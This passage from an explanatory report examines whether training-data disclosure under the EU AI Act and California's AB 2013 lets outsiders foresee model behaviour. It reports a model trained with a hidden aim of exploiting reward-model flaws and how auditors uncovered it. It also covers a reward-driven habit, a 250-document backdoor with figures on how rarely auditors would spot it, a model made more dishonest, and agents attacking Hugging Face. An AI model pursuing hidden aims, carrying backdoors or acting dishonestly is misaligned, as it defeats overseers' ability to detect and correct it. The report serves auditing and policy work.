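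A follow-up experiment tested whether the winners had needed the model's activations. The researcher who took 90 minutes had given the model inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic's researchers later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and found the revealing documents equally well. An auditor with only a searchable copy of the data could therefore have found them.

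That search worked because the documents discuss AI systems that misbehave. An auditor who knew only about the chocolate omelette might search for similar recipes instead, and would find only recipes. Sparse autoencoders were more useful in this case. Some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe concerned flaws in reward models. By turning these features on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which a search of the data could not have done.

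Real audits would often be harder. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and the researchers had taught it about the flaws by training it on documents after pretraining, which left an unusually clear trace. When they had the finished model write from an empty prompt, 2.4 percent of its outputs revealed information about the flaws. They would have expected a rate of about zero if they had mixed the documents into the pretraining text.

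Anthropic points out that a real model's bad aim also may not come from a small set of documents. OpenAI traced its models' references to goblins to a reward that favored them. No article in the corpus described that preference, so an auditor who had the whole corpus but none of the reward scores could have searched it for months without finding the cause.

### What European law requires

The public sees far less than Anthropic's three winning teams did. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template they must follow as a "common minimal baseline".

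According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office began to enforce it a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The six-page template covers general information about the provider and the model, then the sources of the data, and finally how the provider processed the data.

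OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a typical example from a leading company. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the European market on April 23, 2026, and dated the summary July 29, four days before enforcement began.

| What the provider must state | OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl |
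| Most relevant website domains | Kinds of site, including patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites" |
| Period of crawling | About 2018 to December 2025 |
| Data from users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs |
| Models that generated synthetic data | OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models |
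| Other sources | Data that OpenAI and its vendors created, for example with experienced professionals |

Some of these answers are vague because the template allows it. A provider reports the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The top range has no upper limit, so the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens would be in the same range as a corpus ten times that size.

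Other answers are vague because of how OpenAI chose to fill in the form. The template has a field for the most relevant domain names, and OpenAI named none. OpenAI marked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" for whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to private content.

### A summary and a known habit

GPT-5.5 is an unusual case because we can compare a summary of its training data with a disposition whose history is public. The model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many goblins in its fine-tuning data. In the summary, OpenAI describes the training text only in broad terms, such as web pages, reference works and computer code, and says it filtered the text for quality and safety. Nobody could predict from this description that the model would often mention goblins.

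The field for synthetic data does contain a hint, because OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 there as one of the models that generated data for GPT-5.5. Someone who knew about GPT-5.4's goblin habit could have suspected that GPT-5.5 would learn it from that data. The field could also help a reader look for other traits that a model might pick up from an earlier one, as long as somebody has noticed them in the earlier model.

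It is less helpful with subliminal learning. Preferences hidden in lists of numbers passed most reliably between models with the same starting weights. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, which is some reason to think GPT-5.4 could not easily have passed on such preferences. But OpenAI does not name the specialized internal models that also generated training data, so a reader can't tell what traits they had or what weights they started from.

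Even a carefully completed summary would not include the reward that caused the goblins to spread, because the template has no field for scoring rules or for the tasks a model attempted during reinforcement learning. It also has no field for unsuitable uses of the data, which was the most valuable entry in the clinic's datasheet.

### How well companies comply

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed 242 checks for grading the summaries. Some cover transparency, such as whether the information is complete and consistent, and others cover usefulness, such as whether the people who need it can find and understand it. By January 2026 they had found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and had graded five documents from other providers.

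The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The lowest grades, a D and an F, went to a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary. The document's answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows the laws on personal information.

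These grades measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how much an outsider could predict about the model. Bria AI, which reported training its model only on licensed data, received a B+ and an A. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the template requires relatively little disclosure about licensed data. A company could therefore earn high grades while revealing very little about its training data.

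Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post by the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, reports that the group had found 39 by August 7, 2026. Most of the 38 it had graded received a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

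Based on a preliminary analysis, the group believed that another 20 models should have had a summary but did not. That number depends on which models need their own summary. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab planned to start treating such models as separate.

### California's law

California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2013, in September 2024. The legislature later amended it, and its current wording appears in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022, that are publicly available to Californians. Developers had to post documentation of their training data on their websites by January 1, 2026, and must now do so before every new release or substantial modification.

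The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers 12 items listed in the law. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the collection period and the dates of first use. They must state whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. They must also describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data.

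Those last two requirements resemble the questions in a datasheet, and the European template has no separate fields for them. California requires less than the template does about synthetic data. A developer must state whether it used synthetic data and may explain why, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated it. So a reader of the California documentation might not learn that text from GPT-5.4 was used to train GPT-5.5.

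The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, as well as military and national security systems that only federal bodies can use. The public will therefore learn least about some of the systems that could do the most damage if they behaved unexpectedly, although the government may have other ways to inspect them.

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to overturn the law. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused on March 4, 2026, to suspend enforcement while the case continues. xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared skeptical of the company's case at a November 18 hearing and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force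 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### What legislators wanted from disclosure

Legislators wrote both laws for purposes other than exposing hidden aims, so it would be unfair to criticize either for failing to do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed.

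California intended its AI disclosure law to help consumers. The law's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted people to be able to "better evaluate if they have confidence in the AI system", according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, a law firm article. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has since defended the law in court, arguing that it serves an important public interest in transparency.

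A fairer criticism is that companies often fail to give people the help these laws are meant to provide. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of her drawings. She may learn from the California documentation where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. She could judge whether to worry about the site where she posts her work if a European summary named the most important websites, but so far no provider's summary does.

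Irwin's aim is more closely related to dispositions. A person deciding whether to trust a system wants to know how it will behave, and a summary of its data can help somewhat. A parent might reasonably hesitate to use a medical chatbot trained almost entirely on text about adults. But the most alarming behavior in the experiments on insecure code, bad advice and lists of numbers would have surprised a consumer who had read a truthful summary.

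### Grading the companies

Training data is also a weak point in wider measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these cover how a company acquires its data, three cover how it processes them, and five cover properties of the data, such as the amount, the mix of languages and whether anyone outside the company has direct access.

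The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney each received 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from questions that were in the training data.

In 2024 the average was 58. It then fell partly because Wan and colleagues revised the index's indicators and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

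Several indicators would help someone anticipate a model's behavior. One gives companies credit for naming the models from which a new model derives, including any teacher it learned to imitate. Another gives credit for describing the learning objective at each stage of training, which neither the European template nor the California law explicitly covers. Others give credit for publishing the instructions given to people who wrote training examples, which might reveal a habit more clearly than a thousand of the examples.

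Even so, most of the indicators on data sources cover only the five largest sources of each kind. A company could get full credit for them without mentioning a small dataset that had a large effect, such as the one about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### Why small amounts of data matter

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is a response that the model gives only when it encounters a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The number of documents needed stayed about the same for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger models learned from far more text. The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, so more complicated misbehavior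 might require more documents.

A simple calculation shows how unlikely an outsider would be to come across them. Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the average document has 1,000, which makes 10 billion documents. If k of the N documents carry the backdoor and an auditor reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With k at 250, one document in 40 million carries the backdoor. An auditor who read a million documents would have a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a backdoored one. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read about 120 million, and would still need to recognize the document as suspicious.

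A summary could not reveal the backdoor, because the 250 documents would add about 250,000 tokens, or 0.0000025 percent of the corpus, and would not change any answer in the European template. A complete list of websites might include the one the documents came from, but only among a great many others. An auditor who knew the trigger phrase could find the documents in a searchable corpus. Without the phrase, the auditor would have to think of another query, as the researchers did when they searched for AI systems with concerning behaviors.

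A visible problem, such as the insecure code, is much easier to find in a fine-tuning dataset of 6,000 examples than in a whole corpus. Disclosure would therefore be more useful if developers separately described small datasets used late in training, instead of including them in a total of more than 10 trillion tokens.

### Comparing levels of access

The table below compares five levels of access to information about a model's training. At every level, outsiders can use the finished product, and each level includes the information in the rows above it.

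| What outsiders can see | Dispositions they could foresee or explain | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the data | None from the data, though tests could reveal a habit such as the hiring assistant's gap | The cause of the habit, and anything the model does only outside tests |
| A public summary | Broad weaknesses, such as poor performance in languages the data hardly cover; some habits of a named earlier model | Effects of particular examples or small datasets |
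| A full list of sources, with amounts and authors | Errors that come from neglected groups; a risk of subliminal learning from a teacher with a bad history | The difference between insecure code that users requested and insecure code they did not |
| A searchable corpus | Habits and facts that appear openly in the text, such as programs that cheat or the 52 invented flaws | Preferences hidden in numbers; aims that come from rewards; anything nobody thinks to search for |
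| The corpus, training code and saved copies of the weights | Effects that researchers can test by changing the data and retraining; the stage at which a tendency appeared | Behavior nobody tests, and effects that depend on unpublished scores |

More access does not always make prediction possible. Only retraining, which requires the last level of access, could show how differently the BERT copies would turn out.

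Outsiders gain the most from that last level, because they can remove an example, train the model again and see what changes instead of guessing what the example does. Most of the attribution and forecasting tools also need both the examples and a model. Many of the experiments on how data shape dispositions were possible only because developers had released so much. Tice and colleagues began their work on stories about AI with a model from the *Deep Ignorance* project, and the study of when persona vectors form relied on saved copies of OLMo 3.

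Even if a developer published everything, outsiders could not afford to repeat the pretraining of a leading commercial model. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their own training runs, although their models were far smaller. Outsiders could still fine-tune copies, search the corpus and compare saved weights from different stages.

Companies also have reasons not to publish a whole corpus. It may contain personal information or text they have no right to redistribute, and competitors could use it. An openly licensed corpus such as the Common Pile avoids much of the legal problem but leaves out much of what commercial developers use.

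### Showing the data to inspectors

A developer could instead show its data and model to a few outsiders in confidence, much as Anthropic did with the teams in its game. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that companies are expected to meet most of their AI Act duties through internal and confidential documents, and that the public summary is an exception. European regulators may therefore be able to learn more than the public.

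Confidential access can reveal much more than a summary. It allowed Wijk and colleagues to describe the messages and reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. Inspectors who rely on a developer's cooperation may see only what the developer chooses to show them, and the public has to take the inspectors' word for what they found. Publication lets anyone look, including people with suspicions that no inspector has thought of.

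For the hiring assistant, an inspector would also need access to the company that adapted the model. The European duty would cover the provider of the original general-purpose model, but probably not a company that fine-tuned it only to rank its own applicants. California's law probably wouldn't cover that company either, because the assistant is not available to the public. The ten years of hiring records could therefore remain private even if the original developer fully complied. To find out whether the assistant had learned to please recruiters, an inspector would need its weights and a log of which rankings the recruiters approved.
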